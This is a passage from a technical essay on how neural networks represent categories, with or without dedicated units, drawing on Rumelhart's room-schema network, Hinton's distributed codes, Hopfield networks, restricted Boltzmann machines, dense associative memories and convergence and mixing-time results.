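The peak the network reaches may not be the highest one. The handbook demonstrates this with a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. The network has two units for each of the eight corners, one for each reading. In a correct reading, eight units are on, each with a bias of 0.2, and 12 connections of weight 0.4 join them, so the goodness is 4.8 + 1.6 = 6.4. But sometimes the network stops with four corners read one way and four the other. Only eight connections then join active units, and the goodness is 3.2 + 1.6 = 4.8. Changing any single unit would not raise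 the goodness, so the network stays there. One remedy is to make the updates partly random and slowly reduce the randomness, which lets the network step down from a low peak and find a higher one.

For rooms, several peaks are exactly what the researchers wanted, since each type of room should have its own.

### One descriptor fills in a room

In each of five runs, the researchers clamped two descriptors at 1. One was always "ceiling", to indicate that the input was about a room. When the other was "oven", "coffee cup" came on weakly, followed by "sink" and "refrigerator", then "small", then "toaster" and "coffee pot". The network settled with 15 descriptors on: ceiling, walls, window, drapes, small, telephone, clock, coffee cup, coffee pot, stove, sink, refrigerator, toaster, cupboard and oven. Clamping "desk", "bathtub", "sofa" or "bed" produced a typical office, bathroom, living room or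 bedroom in the same way.

The network's 40 two-valued units can form 2⁴⁰ patterns, about 1.1 trillion, but whenever the researchers started it from a single descriptor, it ended in one of just five patterns.

None of the 40 descriptors names a type of room, so the network's five room types come only from correlations among the descriptors. But the two participants always had a named type of room in mind when they answered, so the data already fell into five groups. Descriptions of real rooms, which include studio flats and kitchens that double as dining rooms, might not produce such a clean result.

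The published runs show the network's state after every 20 updates, in about 20 columns, so a run took roughly 400 single-unit updates, or about ten per unit. If all the units in a brain updated in parallel 20 times a second, the rate Yudkowsky assumed, ten rounds would take half a second. Rumelhart and colleagues suppose that settling takes a few tenths of a second in people. Network 2 needs a tenth of a second at the same rate, so the room network is slower, but it still takes far less than the five minutes in Yudkowsky's tiger example.

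### Rooms between the types

When the researchers clamped both "bed" and "sofa", the network settled on a pattern that they describe as a large, fancy bedroom, with an easy chair, a floor lamp and a fireplace. This pattern matches none of the five default rooms. Its size is "large", between the usual "medium" for a bedroom and "very large" for a living room.

The five size units show how the network works without explicit slots. They inhibit each other, so normally only one can stay active, and which one depends on the rest of the pattern. It is "very small" for a bathroom, "small" for a kitchen and "large" for an office. Rumelhart had wanted defaults that depend on each other, and size does affect the other defaults in turn. For example, when a bedroom is described as large, the network adds a fireplace.

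Windows and drapes form a small schema inside the larger ones. The default office has neither. Its goodness drops if only one is switched on, but recovers almost completely if both are. In an invented example, the rest of the office pattern and the bias together give each unit an input of −4, and the weight between the two units is +7. With both off, they contribute nothing to the goodness. One alone contributes −4, and both together contribute −4 − 4 + 7 = −1. Clamping the window unit on, to represent a window seen in the office, gives the drapes unit an input of −4 + 7 = 3, so it comes on.

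### What 780 connections buy

The room network has 40 × 39/2 = 780 connections. A network like Network 2, with one unit for each type of room, would need 5 × 40 = 200.

The network with a unit for each room type would also get the five default rooms right, in two steps instead of ten rounds. It would be worse at using a window to predict drapes. In an office, the drapes unit would receive input only from the office unit, so it would stay at −4 whether or not there was a window. A window could change the prediction about drapes only by making the room less likely to be an office.

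It would also have trouble with the large, fancy bedroom. Given a bed and a sofa, it would split its probability between "bedroom" and "living room" and average their predictions. The resulting probability of "large" could never exceed the higher of the two predictions. In the room network, the bed and the sofa act on the size units directly, so they can favour a size that is unusual for both room types. That is an improvement only if it matches real rooms with a bed and a sofa, and the researchers judged the result only by whether it looked sensible.

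This flexibility takes fewer extra connections than the difference of 580 suggests. One more link, between window and drapes, would correct the first mistake of the network with a unit for each room type, bringing its total to 201 connections. As with Network 2, the difference also disappears as categories are added. With 20 types of room, the network with dedicated units would need 800 connections, while the room network could store the extra types in its existing 780, up to a limit that Hopfield had estimated for networks of this kind.

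### A schema as a pattern and not an object

Rumelhart and colleagues write that "schemata are not things". The room network stores only the strengths of its connections. When input arrives, groups of units that support each other become active together, and Rumelhart and colleagues call such a group a schema. They had considered treating a schema as a single unit, since a unit also responds to whatever fits it, but a unit has no internal structure or default values.

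Schemata can therefore exist to different degrees. If the connections within a group are strong, activating any part of it activates the rest, and the schema is rigid. If they are weak, the network moves easily from one pattern to another. The researchers plotted goodness for patterns between the default rooms. It stays high everywhere between bedroom, office and living room, so these three are more like separate peaks within one high region. It falls well below zero between bedroom, kitchen and bathroom, which means mixtures of them make very poor rooms.

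Learning becomes gradual too. A program with frames has to decide at some point to create a new frame, and which facts belong in it. A network like this one only adjusts its weights, and it may slowly come to behave as if it had a new schema. (The researchers computed the weights directly from the formula, so they didn't demonstrate this with rooms.)

The example is too limited, however, to support the thesis as a general claim about networks. The room network has no units for room types because its designers gave it only units for descriptors. It shows that defaults, blends and nested schemata are possible without room-type units, but not whether a network free to develop such units would do so. Rumelhart and his colleagues accept that larger systems would need hidden units, which receive input only from other units, to hold some groups together and to carry out certain computations. They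 insist that "in no case should such a unit be confused with a schema", but if one of these units came on for kitchens and only for kitchens, it would be a concept node by the definition used here.

The network is also local in one respect, because it has only one unit for each type of object. A more realistic model would represent "television" as a pattern over many units, and the pattern would vary between the small television in a bedroom and the large one in a living room. The network also cannot represent two different chairs. To do so, it would need a separate set of units for each role that a chair can play in the room.

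### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

The room network shows that a neural network can represent a category without giving it its own unit. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues, including Rumelhart and McClelland, argue that this is often the better way to represent a category.

They see automatic generalisation as a major advantage of distributed patterns. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a network with one isolated unit per species, learning this fact strengthens a connection from the chimpanzee unit but doesn't change the gorilla unit. With distributed patterns, chimpanzees and gorillas share many active units, so whatever the network learns about one also affects the other.

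A minimal version has one unit for what all apes have in common and one for what is peculiar to each species. The prediction that a species likes onions is the sum of the weights from its two active units. All the weights start at zero, and learning changes the active ones by equal amounts. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, both of their weights rise to 0.5, which brings the prediction for chimpanzees to 1. The prediction for gorillas rises to 0.5 because they share the ape unit. The network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. If it keeps making small corrections until its predictions for all three species are correct, the ape weight ends at 0.25 and the chimpanzee weight at 0.75. The prediction for gorillas falls to 0.25, still above where it started. Hinton and colleagues describe the same process in people, who come to suspect that only chimpanzees,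 among the apes, like onions.

In their account, the shared part is a pattern over a group of units, but a single ape unit works just as well in the calculation. The example counts against having a unit for each species with no connection to anything the species share, but not against concept nodes for broader categories. The same effect is a drawback when the items are unrelated and the task is to remember them accurately, and it is then called interference.

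Local units can also generalise if activation spreads among them. McClelland (1981), in *Retrieving General and Specific Information from Stored Knowledge of Specifics*, describes a network with one unit for each of 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each unit has two-way connections to units for the person's name, gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation. The unit for membership of the Jets connects only to the units for individual Jets, and nothing in the network records what Jets are usually like.

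When McClelland activated the Jets unit, activation spread to the 15 members and from there to their properties. After about 200 cycles, the network had settled on an unmarried man in his twenties with only a junior high school education. Each of these properties belongs to nine of the 15 Jets, but no Jet has all three. McClelland could also ask about groups that nobody had thought of in advance. Activating "twenties" and "junior high school" together also activated "burglar", the occupation of all four people who fit that description.

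He then deleted the connection between one of these burglars, Lance, and his occupation. Given the name Lance, the network took about 400 cycles to settle and still filled in "burglar", because three similar people, John, Jim and George, were burglars. It also partly activated "divorced", because two of the three were divorced, although it had a connection between Lance and "married". Increasing the competition between the units for individuals from 0.03 to 0.05 stopped the network from filling in "burglar" and from activating "divorced".

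The room network stores only the frequencies of descriptor pairs, so nobody could recover a single description from it, such as the third office that a participant described. McClelland's network can recall individuals, but it needs a new unit for each one. If the 80 room descriptions had about 15 applicable descriptors each, as the default kitchen has, his method would need 80 additional units and about 1,200 connections.

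Hinton and colleagues count this as a local model but admit that its contrast with distributed codes almost completely disappears. Their argument from generalisation is therefore strongest against local units that work in isolation, which few people had proposed.

### Finding a free unit

Hinton and colleagues assume that, after an early period of development, most learning in the brain changes the strength of existing connections and doesn't grow new ones. If so, a new concept can get its own node only if an unused unit already has connections to the right features.

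They imagine a million units, each with connections to 10,000 others chosen at random. A given unit has a 1 in 100 chance of connecting to any particular other unit, and a 1 in 10¹² chance of connecting to six particular units. With a million candidates, the chance that any unit connects to all six is only 1 in a million.

Other researchers had proposed getting around this problem with layers of intermediate units, which offer so many paths that at least one almost certainly connects any two concept nodes. Hinton and colleagues reply that each such path permanently occupies several units and wastes nearly all of their other connections.

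However, the figure of one in a million depends on requiring six particular features, and categories usually have more features than a node needs. If a concept has 30 typical features and connections to any five of them are enough, about a dozen of the million units will qualify by chance. The argument is much stronger for a concept that depends on an exact combination of features, but it is weak for artificial networks whose designers can add a unit and connect it to whatever they like.

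In a distributed code, a new concept is a new stable pattern over existing units, so the network avoids this search problem but still has to find a suitable pattern. Hinton and colleagues warn against choosing one at random, since that would require large changes to the weights and would damage other knowledge. They see an advantage in patterns because they can develop in small steps, and one concept can slowly split into two variants. A single unit can't divide this way unless the network can copy it along with all its connections.

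### Coarse coding

The argument about efficiency starts with encoding the position of a dot on a square. A local code divides the square into small zones that don't overlap and gives each zone a unit. With 100 units in a 10 × 10 grid, a dot that moves straight across produces ten different codes, one per zone. Accuracy here is the number of codes along such a line. In k dimensions, this number grows only as the kth root of the number of units, so ten codes along each of six dimensions would take a million units.

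A coarse code uses large, overlapping zones. Suppose there are n circular zones with radius r and randomly placed centres, and each unit is active whenever the dot is inside its zone. The code changes each time the dot enters or leaves a zone, so it changes twice for each zone the dot crosses. The dot crosses every zone whose centre is within r of its path. On a square with sides of length 1, those centres lie in a strip of width 2r, so the dot crosses about 2rn zones and the code changes about 4rn times. With 100 units and a radius of 0.1, the dot crosses about 20 zones and produces about 40 codes, four times as many as the grid provides. With a radius of 0.2, it produces about 80.

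In k dimensions, the strip becomes a cylinder around the path. Its length is fixed and its cross-section has k − 1 dimensions, so its volume is proportional to r^(k−1). Therefore:

accuracy ∝ n × r^(k−1)

For an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify, doubling the radius of each unit's zone multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵ = 32. Accuracy improves even though each unit is less specific, because many more units are active for any one edge, and together they locate it more precisely than any single small zone did.

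Hinton and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't hold for every radius. Zones as large as the whole space would be useless, and long before they reached that size, several dots would fall into the same zones and the code could no longer separate them. As a rule of thumb, a zone should be about as wide as the distance between things that are present at the same time. Coarse coding also works only if similar things should have similar effects, because neighbouring dots activate nearly the same units. Coarseness tends to increase when one coarse code drives another, a problem Hinton and colleagues leave to further research.

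Categories are rarely points in a continuous space, so the chapter extends the idea to sets. A unit can stand for a set of items, and the network identifies an item by the combination of sets it belongs to. The best sets are those whose membership implies something about membership in others. Birds are a very good example, since being a bird implies having feathers and laying eggs. A concept node is therefore a coarse unit with respect to individual animals, and the efficiency argument against giving every sparrow its own unit is compatible with having one unit for birds.

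### Attaching a name

Hinton and colleagues concede that a single unit is a convenient "handle" for a name. It seems much harder to attach an arbitrary fact to a pattern that shares its units with many others.

They tested that intuition on the link between a word's spelling and its meaning. Their network had 30 units for letters, 30 for elements of meaning and a middle layer of 20 units, each of which helped represent many words. It learned 20 three-letter words with randomly chosen meanings and produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. This showed that a distributed code can store arbitrary pairs, but the middle layer was no smaller than it would have been with one unit for each word.

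The saving appears with larger vocabularies. Let each word activate u middle units, let each of those respond to w words, and let any one element of meaning occur in a proportion p of all words. An element becomes active if it receives input from every active middle unit. The probability that this happens by accident, to an element that doesn't belong to the word, is:

f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

With p = 0.01, w = 100 and u = 40, f is about one in 100 million. Each middle unit responds to 100 words and each word activates 40 middle units, so there are 2.5 words (100/40) for every middle unit, and 5,000 words need only 2,000 units. Using fewer units than words depends on p being small, because errors increase quickly when elements of meaning are common.

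Deleting a middle unit from the same network slightly raised the error rate for several words, whereas deleting a word unit would wipe out one word entirely. In 10,000 tests with one unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition caused by some brain injuries, in which a patient may read the word "peach" aloud as "apricot". Defenders of local codes have since contested the chapter's conclusions, largely with evidence about single neurons.

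None of the room network's 40 units stands for the name of a room type, so the network can fill in a kitchen's descriptors but can't produce the word "kitchen". Somebody could add a unit for the name and connect it to all 40 descriptors, which would bring the total to 820 connections and give the network a concept node for kitchens.

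## Associative memories with and without memory units

The room network can be built with or without a concept node. For one large class of networks, these two designs are descriptions of the same system. A network whose features connect directly to each other can give every combination of features exactly the same probability as a network whose features connect only to central units. Physicists worked this out for associative memories, which retrieve a whole stored item from a part of it. The equivalence depends on the kind of central unit.

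### The Hopfield network

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier. A good memory should return the full reference from only the second author and the year, even if the name is misspelt. His network has N units, all connected to each other, with none of them dedicated to a particular stored item.

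In the version that is now standard, every unit has the value +1 or −1. To store P patterns, let ξ_iμ be the value of unit i in pattern μ. The weight between units i and j is then:

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_iμ ξ_jμ

This is a form of Hebb's rule, which here also gives a negative weight to two units that usually disagree. If s_i is the current value of unit i, the energy is:

E = −½ Σ_(i≠j) J_ij s_i s_j = −(N/2) Σ_μ m_μ² + constant

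Here m_μ is the overlap between the current state and pattern μ, the average of ξ_iμ s_i over all units. It is 1 when the state matches the pattern exactly and close to 0 for an unrelated random state. Dehghani (2026) points out in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that this form of the energy makes the design easy to understand, since a network that lowers its energy has to increase its overlap with a stored pattern. Every pattern contributes to every weight, so no single connection holds a pattern.

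The patterns also interfere with each other. When the network is in pattern 1, each unit receives an input of about 1 in the correct direction, plus a random-looking contribution from the other patterns with a variance of about P/N. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half changed in fewer than five places, and the rest turned into something quite different. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15N patterns. Dehghani credits the more exact figure of 0.138N to later work by Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, and stresses that it applies only to very large networks without noise that use Hebb's rule to store independent random patterns. Other learning rules can store nearly N patterns.

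Some attractors are not stored patterns. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 units and ran it from random starting states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its mirror image and 5 per cent ended very near one, but 10 per cent ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. A state that gives each unit its majority value across three stored patterns, for example, can be stable. An attractor is therefore weak evidence of a stored category.

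The limit also affects the resources Network 1 needs. With a thousand features, Hebb's rule can store about 138 random patterns, so 500 categories would be too many. For 40 units the limit is five or six, which suggests that the room network could not have stored 20 types of room either, although its patterns weren't random and its weights came from a different formula.

### Summing over the central units

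*Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) contrasts two explanations for why features occur together. They may influence each other directly, or they may share a common input. Restricted Boltzmann machines take the second approach. They have a layer of visible units for the features and a layer of hidden units, with connections only between the layers. The network updates its units at random, and in the long run each state occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−βE), where E is the state's energy and a high β means little noise.

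Barra, Bernacchia and colleagues (2012), in *On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*, studied a version in which the visible units have the values ±1 and each hidden unit can have any real value. There is one hidden unit for each stored pattern, and its weights to the visible units are the pattern itself, up to a constant scale. For a single hidden unit with value z, let a = Σ_i ξ_i s_i be its input from the visible units. The energy is:

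z²/2 − az = (z − a)²/2 − a²/2

To find the probability of a visible pattern whatever the value of z, one adds up e^(−βE) over all values of z. The term (z − a)²/2 produces a bell curve centred on a. Moving a bell curve sideways doesn't change the area under it, so this term contributes the same constant for every visible pattern. Only the other term is left:

−a²/2 = −½ Σ_i Σ_j ξ_i ξ_j s_i s_j

This is the energy of a Hopfield network that stores the pattern ξ. Each additional hidden unit adds a term of the same form, so P hidden units give a Hopfield network that stores P patterns.

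For example, we can replace the direct connections in the bird network with one hidden unit that has a weight of 1 to each of the three features: feathers, beak and eggs. If all three features agree, a is 3 or −3 and the energy is −4.5. If one disagrees, a is 1 or −1 and the energy is −0.5. The original network had energies of −3 and +1, so both new energies are 1.5 lower, and a constant difference has no effect on the probabilities. In the same way, Network 1 with all its weights equal to 1 is equivalent to a network with five features and one continuous unit in the centre, which is how Network 2 is wired.

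The two networks are equivalent in how often each visible pattern occurs, but they don't necessarily pass through the same states in the same order. Barra and colleagues checked the equivalence by simulating 1,000 visible units with 50 to 200 hidden units. The results fitted the limits for Hopfield networks, about 140 patterns with little noise and about 60 with moderate noise. With strong noise, the network retrieved nothing. So giving each memory its own unit of this kind doesn't raise the capacity.

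### When the trade saves connections

The Hopfield network has N(N − 1)/2 connections, and the two-layer network has N × P. The two-layer network has fewer whenever P is less than (N − 1)/2. It also has P more units to update.

With Hebb's rule and random patterns, a Hopfield network stops working at 0.138N patterns, well below that break-even point. With 1,000 features and 138 patterns, the two-layer network needs 138,000 connections and the Hopfield network needs 499,500. Yudkowsky's claim that a central unit saves connections therefore holds for any number of categories that this kind of Network 1 can store, and the break-even point matters only for learning rules that can store more.

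The reverse conversion works for any set of symmetric weights, including ones with exceptions such as "red objects never glow", but the equivalent network may need as many as N − 1 continuous hidden units. It would then have N(N − 1) connections, twice as many as the original.

The equivalence also shows exactly what removing a category from Network 1 would involve. Deleting the hidden unit for pattern μ has the same effect as subtracting ξ_iμ ξ_jμ/N from every weight of the Hopfield network. With 1,000 features, deleting that one unit is equivalent to making small changes to 499,500 weights.

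But the hidden units don't have to represent individual patterns. Suppose one hidden unit represents pattern A and receives input a, while another represents pattern B and receives input b. Together they contribute −(a² + b²)/2 to the energy. Two units with inputs (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 would contribute the same amount, because the squares of these inputs also add up to a² + b². Replacing the original pair with these units would therefore leave the behavior of the visible units unchanged, but neither new unit would represent A or B, and deleting either one would damage both memories. This is the same rotation that hid the bird category in a layer of two units, and no test of the visible units could detect it.

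Patterns for real categories are usually correlated, and Hebb's rule stores correlated patterns badly. Smart and Zilman (2021) encountered this problem with real data in *On the Mapping Between Hopfield Networks and Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. The projection rule can store any P linearly independent patterns, and they proved that the resulting network also has an equivalent with P continuous hidden units. The weights of these units are the patterns after they have been made perpendicular to each other. Changing the order of the patterns changes the hidden units but not the visible behaviour.

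They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They averaged the images of each digit to get ten patterns, converted these into the weights of ten hidden units, and then trained the network in the usual way. The calculated weights were a good starting point, since they looked much the same after 50 passes through the data as before training. A network that started from random weights needed more than 25 passes to reach a similar level. The method requires labelled images, unlike ordinary training of such a network.

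### A central unit with two values

The centre of Network 2 stood for a choice between blegg and rube, so it had two possible values, and this changes the result. Let the hidden unit h be +1 or −1, with the same weight w to every feature x_i, and let β be 1. The energy is −h w Σx, where Σx is the sum of the features. Adding up the two possible values of h gives:

e^(wΣx) + e^(−wΣx) = 2 cosh(wΣx)

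Apart from a constant, the visible units therefore have the energy −log cosh(wΣx). *'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines* (2019) gives the general form of this term, with a bias for the hidden unit. For small values of u = wΣx, it expands as:

−log cosh u = −u²/2 + u⁴/12 − u⁶/45 + …

The u² term contains products of two features, as in a Hopfield network. The u⁴ term also contains products of four different features, and the u⁶ term contains products of six. A network with only pairwise weights has no terms for these products of four or six features.

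With three features this makes no difference, because the sum can only be ±1 or ±3 and a suitable pairwise weight reproduces the one gap in energy. With four features, the sum can be 0, ±2 or ±4. If w is 1, the energies are 0, −1.33 and −3.31, so complete agreement lowers the energy 2.5 times as much as agreement among three. In a network with equal pairwise weights, this ratio is always 4. The exact expression for the two-valued unit is:

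log cosh(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) = 1.076 + 0.413 × (sum over the six pairs) − 0.249 × x₁x₂x₃x₄

The four-way term is more than half as large as each pairwise term, and no choice of pairwise weights can replace it.

The extra terms stop evidence from growing without limit. For large inputs, log cosh u grows in proportion to u, while u²/2 keeps getting steeper. With a two-valued centre, the log odds that an unobserved feature is +1 cannot exceed 2w, however many other features point the same way. With a continuous centre, the log odds are 2w² times the sum of the other features, so they have no upper limit. For the bleggs, 2w is ln 9 and the prediction levels off at 0.9, which is the correct limit and the one Network 1 exceeded.

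Mehta and colleagues (2018), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, give the general rule that the order-n interaction term depends on the nth cumulant of the hidden unit's distribution. A bell curve has only two cumulants that can be nonzero, its mean and its variance, so it produces no interactions beyond pairs. A two-valued unit has cumulants of arbitrarily high order.

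High-order interactions can still be too weak to matter. In *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Di Sarra and Roudi (2026) calculated the interactions produced by weights drawn at random from a bell curve. Strong high-order interactions were rare and hard to learn for most types of hidden unit, including two-valued ones. The exception was hidden units whose average response grows exponentially with their input. Their average interaction gets stronger with each added feature if the weights' mean plus half their variance exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

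### One unit for each memory

High-order terms are useful for memory. In 2016, Krotov and Hopfield proposed dense associative memories, which replace the square in Hopfield's energy with a steeper function F:

E = −Σ_μ F(Σ_i ξ_iμ s_i)

With F(x) = x², this is the original network. With x³ or x⁴, a pattern that matches the current state well counts for much more than many patterns that match it slightly, so there is less interference. Dehghani gives a formula for the number of random patterns that a large network can hold without a single wrong unit. If F(x) = xⁿ, it is N^(n−1) / (2 (2n − 3)!! ln N), where the double exclamation mark means the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. For 100 features, this gives roughly:

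| Power n | Patterns held without error | Connections with one unit per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 360 | 36,000 |
| 4 | 7,200 | 720,000 |

Implementing a cubic energy directly requires connections that join three units at once, which ordinary synapses don't do. *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2020) showed that pairwise connections are enough if the network has a second group of units. Feature neurons connect only to memory neurons, and each memory neuron's weights store one pattern. If the memory neurons respond much faster than the feature neurons, the feature neurons behave as if they had the steep energy. The choice of F determines how the memory neurons respond to their input.

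The construction is wired like Network 2, with one concept node for each memory. Its energy never increases as long as the weights are the same in both directions and each neuron's output rises with its input. But the number of memories can't exceed the number of memory neurons, so the large capacities in the table require thousands of extra neurons.

### Hidden units that combine

*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) attributes this limit to how the memory neurons respond. In the earlier models, recall is winner-take-all. One hidden unit becomes strongly active and the others stay quiet, so each unit can hold only one memory. In the paper's model, a hidden unit instead outputs 1 if its input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, whatever the other hidden units do.

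If the weights are random and there are many more visible than hidden units, the hidden units' weight patterns are almost perpendicular to each other. Each hidden unit therefore gets back from the visible units roughly its own output, plus a little interference from the other hidden units. An active unit receives about 1 and an inactive one about 0, so with a threshold of ½ both stay as they are. This makes every combination of active and inactive hidden units stable, which gives 2^H stable states for H hidden units, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 hidden units.

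Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues derived a bound that determines how many visible units this requires. With 50 hidden and 5,000 visible units, the chance that a given combination is unstable is at most about 0.00002. With 50 hidden and 784 visible units, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't limit the chance of instability.

The second case has the dimensions of their experiment on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. Instead of having random weights, the network in that experiment learned weights that reproduced each image as closely as possible after passing it to the hidden units and back. With 50 hidden units, the 60,000 training images led to 57,913 different stable states. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, a network with 500 hidden and 3,072 visible units reached 49,982 different stable states for 50,000 images.

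In the comparison on MNIST, each of the earlier models had 50 hidden units and 50 stored images. A classifier correctly recognised the digit in 2 to 90 per cent of the images they recalled, depending on the model. For the new network with all 60,000 images, the figure was 98 per cent. Recognising the digit is a weaker test than checking whether the recalled image is the same as the original. The new network's stable states are combinations of 50 learned components, and its 39,200 weights cannot store 10¹⁵ arbitrarily chosen images.

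None of the hidden units stands for a digit. Two images of a 6 activate different but overlapping sets of units. To find out how much information about the categories survives, Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues trained classifiers on the recalled patterns and tested them on images the network hadn't stored:

| What the classifier received | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled hidden activity | 95% | 40% |
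| Recalled image | 98% | 56% |
| Original image | 99% | 88% |

Two handwritten 6s share many pixels, while two photographs of dogs may share very few. The hidden units learned to reproduce pixels, so they group images by category only when images in the same category already have similar pixels. (The classifier for the hidden activity was also simpler than the classifier for images.) A network can therefore store tens of thousands of individual items in a distributed code and still represent their categories poorly.

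Deleting a hidden unit should also have different effects in the two kinds of network. In a winner-take-all network, it removes one memory and leaves the rest. In a network with threshold units, it removes one component from every memory that used that unit, and any two memories that differed only in that component become identical.

### Why one-at-a-time updating stops

Yudkowsky also complained about the speed of Network 1. The network must settle because every change of a unit's value lowers its energy, and Hopfield proved this for all networks of his type. If the value of unit i differs from the sign of its total input h_i, the unit flips and the energy falls by 2|h_i|.

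The proof requires symmetric weights, units that update one at a time, and no connections from a unit to itself. The stable state the network reaches may be the wrong one, as with the Necker cube.

For Hebb's rule, the same argument limits the number of flips. The factor 1/N has no effect on the flips, so we can drop it, which makes all weights whole numbers between −P and P. Each flip then lowers the energy by at least 2, and the range of possible energies is at most P × N(N − 1), so there can be at most P × N(N − 1)/2 flips. This limit is ten for Network 1 with a single pattern and 49,500 for a network of 100 units with ten patterns, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states.

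If all units update at the same moment, a network can oscillate, like the two units that swap values for ever, and its energy may even rise. Another quantity still never increases:

F(t) = −Σ_i Σ_j J_ij s_i(t + 1) s_j(t)

From one step to the next, F changes by −Σ_i [s_i(t + 1) − s_i(t − 1)] h_i(t). Each unit's contribution to this change is zero or negative, because s_i(t + 1) has the same sign as h_i(t). If no input is exactly zero, every unit has the value it had two steps earlier once F stops falling. A network with symmetric weights that updates all its units at once therefore either stops changing or alternates between two patterns forever.

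The two-layer design allows fast parallel updating without the risk of oscillation, provided the layers take turns. Units in the same layer have no connections to each other, so updating a whole layer at once has the same effect as updating its units one by one.

### How many rounds recall takes

A network that is guaranteed to stop may still take a long time to do so. Hopfield measured how long networks of 30 units took to reach their final behaviour when the weights were random and differed in the two directions between units, a case his proof doesn't cover. They took about four updates per unit, or about a fifth of a second if each unit updates 20 times a second. They usually ended in a stable state, but sometimes in a simple cycle or in aimless movement among a few similar states.

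When a network recalls a stored pattern, the size of the interference gives an estimate of how many units will be wrong after one round of updates. Dehghani simulated 400 units with 18 random patterns and started the network from a pattern with 28 per cent of its units flipped. The overlap with the correct pattern was 0.44, and the interference had a standard deviation of about 0.21. If all units updated at once, a unit would be wrong only when the interference exceeded 0.44 in the wrong direction, which happens about 2 per cent of the time, so one round would reduce the errors from 112 units to about seven. Dehghani's simulation updated one unit at a time and recovered the whole pattern. The estimate works only for the first round, because the remaining errors are no longer independent of the stored patterns. It is also less accurate near the capacity limit, where the interference is nearly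 as strong as the signal.

Some later designs need only one update. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer and colleagues, 2020) analysed networks whose units have continuous values. Such a network compares its current state with every stored pattern and replaces the state with a weighted average of the patterns. The weights add up to 1, and each is proportional to e^(β × match), so small differences in the match have large effects. The paper proved that the error after one update shrinks exponentially as the separation between the pattern and the most similar other stored pattern grows, a result that *Hopular* (2022) restates.

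If a network stores 1,000 patterns, β is 1, and the correct pattern's match score is 15 higher than any other, the other patterns get a combined weight of at most 999 × e^(−15), or about 0.0003. With a lead of 5, this limit is 6.7, which guarantees nothing because the weights sum to 1, and the result may be a blend of patterns. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) proves a stronger result for a rule that can give patterns a weight of exactly zero. With this rule, one update retrieves the correct pattern perfectly if its lead is at least m/β, where m is a constant of the rule.

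The requirement that patterns be well separated is a problem for categories, because their members resemble each other. Dehghani notes that such a network can settle on the average of a group of similar patterns. That average is an error when the goal is to retrieve one particular sparrow, but it is the right result when the goal is to find out what sparrows are like, and the network produces it without a unit for sparrows.

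This single update is also less different from Network 2 than it sounds. Krotov and Hopfield showed that their feature and memory neurons reproduce it, with activity going from the features to one unit per pattern and back again. These are the same two steps, in and out, that made Network 2 fast. (The update has the same formula as attention, the operation by which language models combine information from different words, in the special case where the patterns being compared and the patterns being averaged are the same.)

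### Where slowness is real

A fully connected network can be extremely slow to approach its long-run probabilities. Suppose n units are all connected with a weight of 1/n. This is a Hopfield network with one stored pattern and its mirror image, which physicists call the Curie–Weiss model. At each step, a randomly chosen unit updates to +1 or −1 with probabilities that depend on its input and on β. The mixing time is the number of steps before the probabilities of all states are close to their long-run values, whatever the starting state.

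Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, proved how it depends on β, which here also measures the strength of the coupling:

- If β is below 1, the mixing time is about n ln n / (2(1 − β)). For 1,000 units and a β of 0.5, this is 6,900 steps, or seven per unit.
- If β is exactly 1, it grows in proportion to n^(3/2), which is about 32,000 for 1,000 units, times a constant.
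- If β is above 1, it grows at least exponentially with n.

For the last case, a formula in *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (Ding, Lubetzky and Peres, 2008) gives a mixing time of more than 10⁵⁰ steps with 1,000 units and a β of 1.5.

The network spends nearly all of this time near one of its two attractors, until a rare series of random changes carries it to the other. Levin and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the network on one side. Whenever most of its units became −1, they flipped the sign of every unit. The mixing time then fell back to the order of n ln n, even for strong coupling.

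A network that has recognised a blegg should stay in that attractor, so recall doesn't require crossing to the other one, and the barrier that makes mixing slow also keeps the memory stable. Recall time depends on how fast the network settles on one side, which takes n ln n steps, or ln n per unit, times a constant that depends on β. For ten billion units, ln n is 23, so at 20 updates a second settling takes a little over a second, times that constant. These results don't suggest that a network with symmetric weights and a moderate number of stored patterns would need anything like Yudkowsky's five minutes to recognise a tiger. It would take perhaps two to ten times as long as the two steps of Network 2.

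The complaint is justified when a task requires correct probabilities and the network has to find them by random updating. If an object's features are ambiguous, the network must visit both attractors often enough to show how likely each one is, which it almost never does when coupling is strong. Adding a continuous central unit wouldn't help, because its value follows the sum of the features, the features follow its value, and the noise in a large network is too small to reverse both. Network 2 avoids the delay by computing the probability directly, in a single pass through a two-valued unit.

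## How categories form during training: from a four-item example to language models

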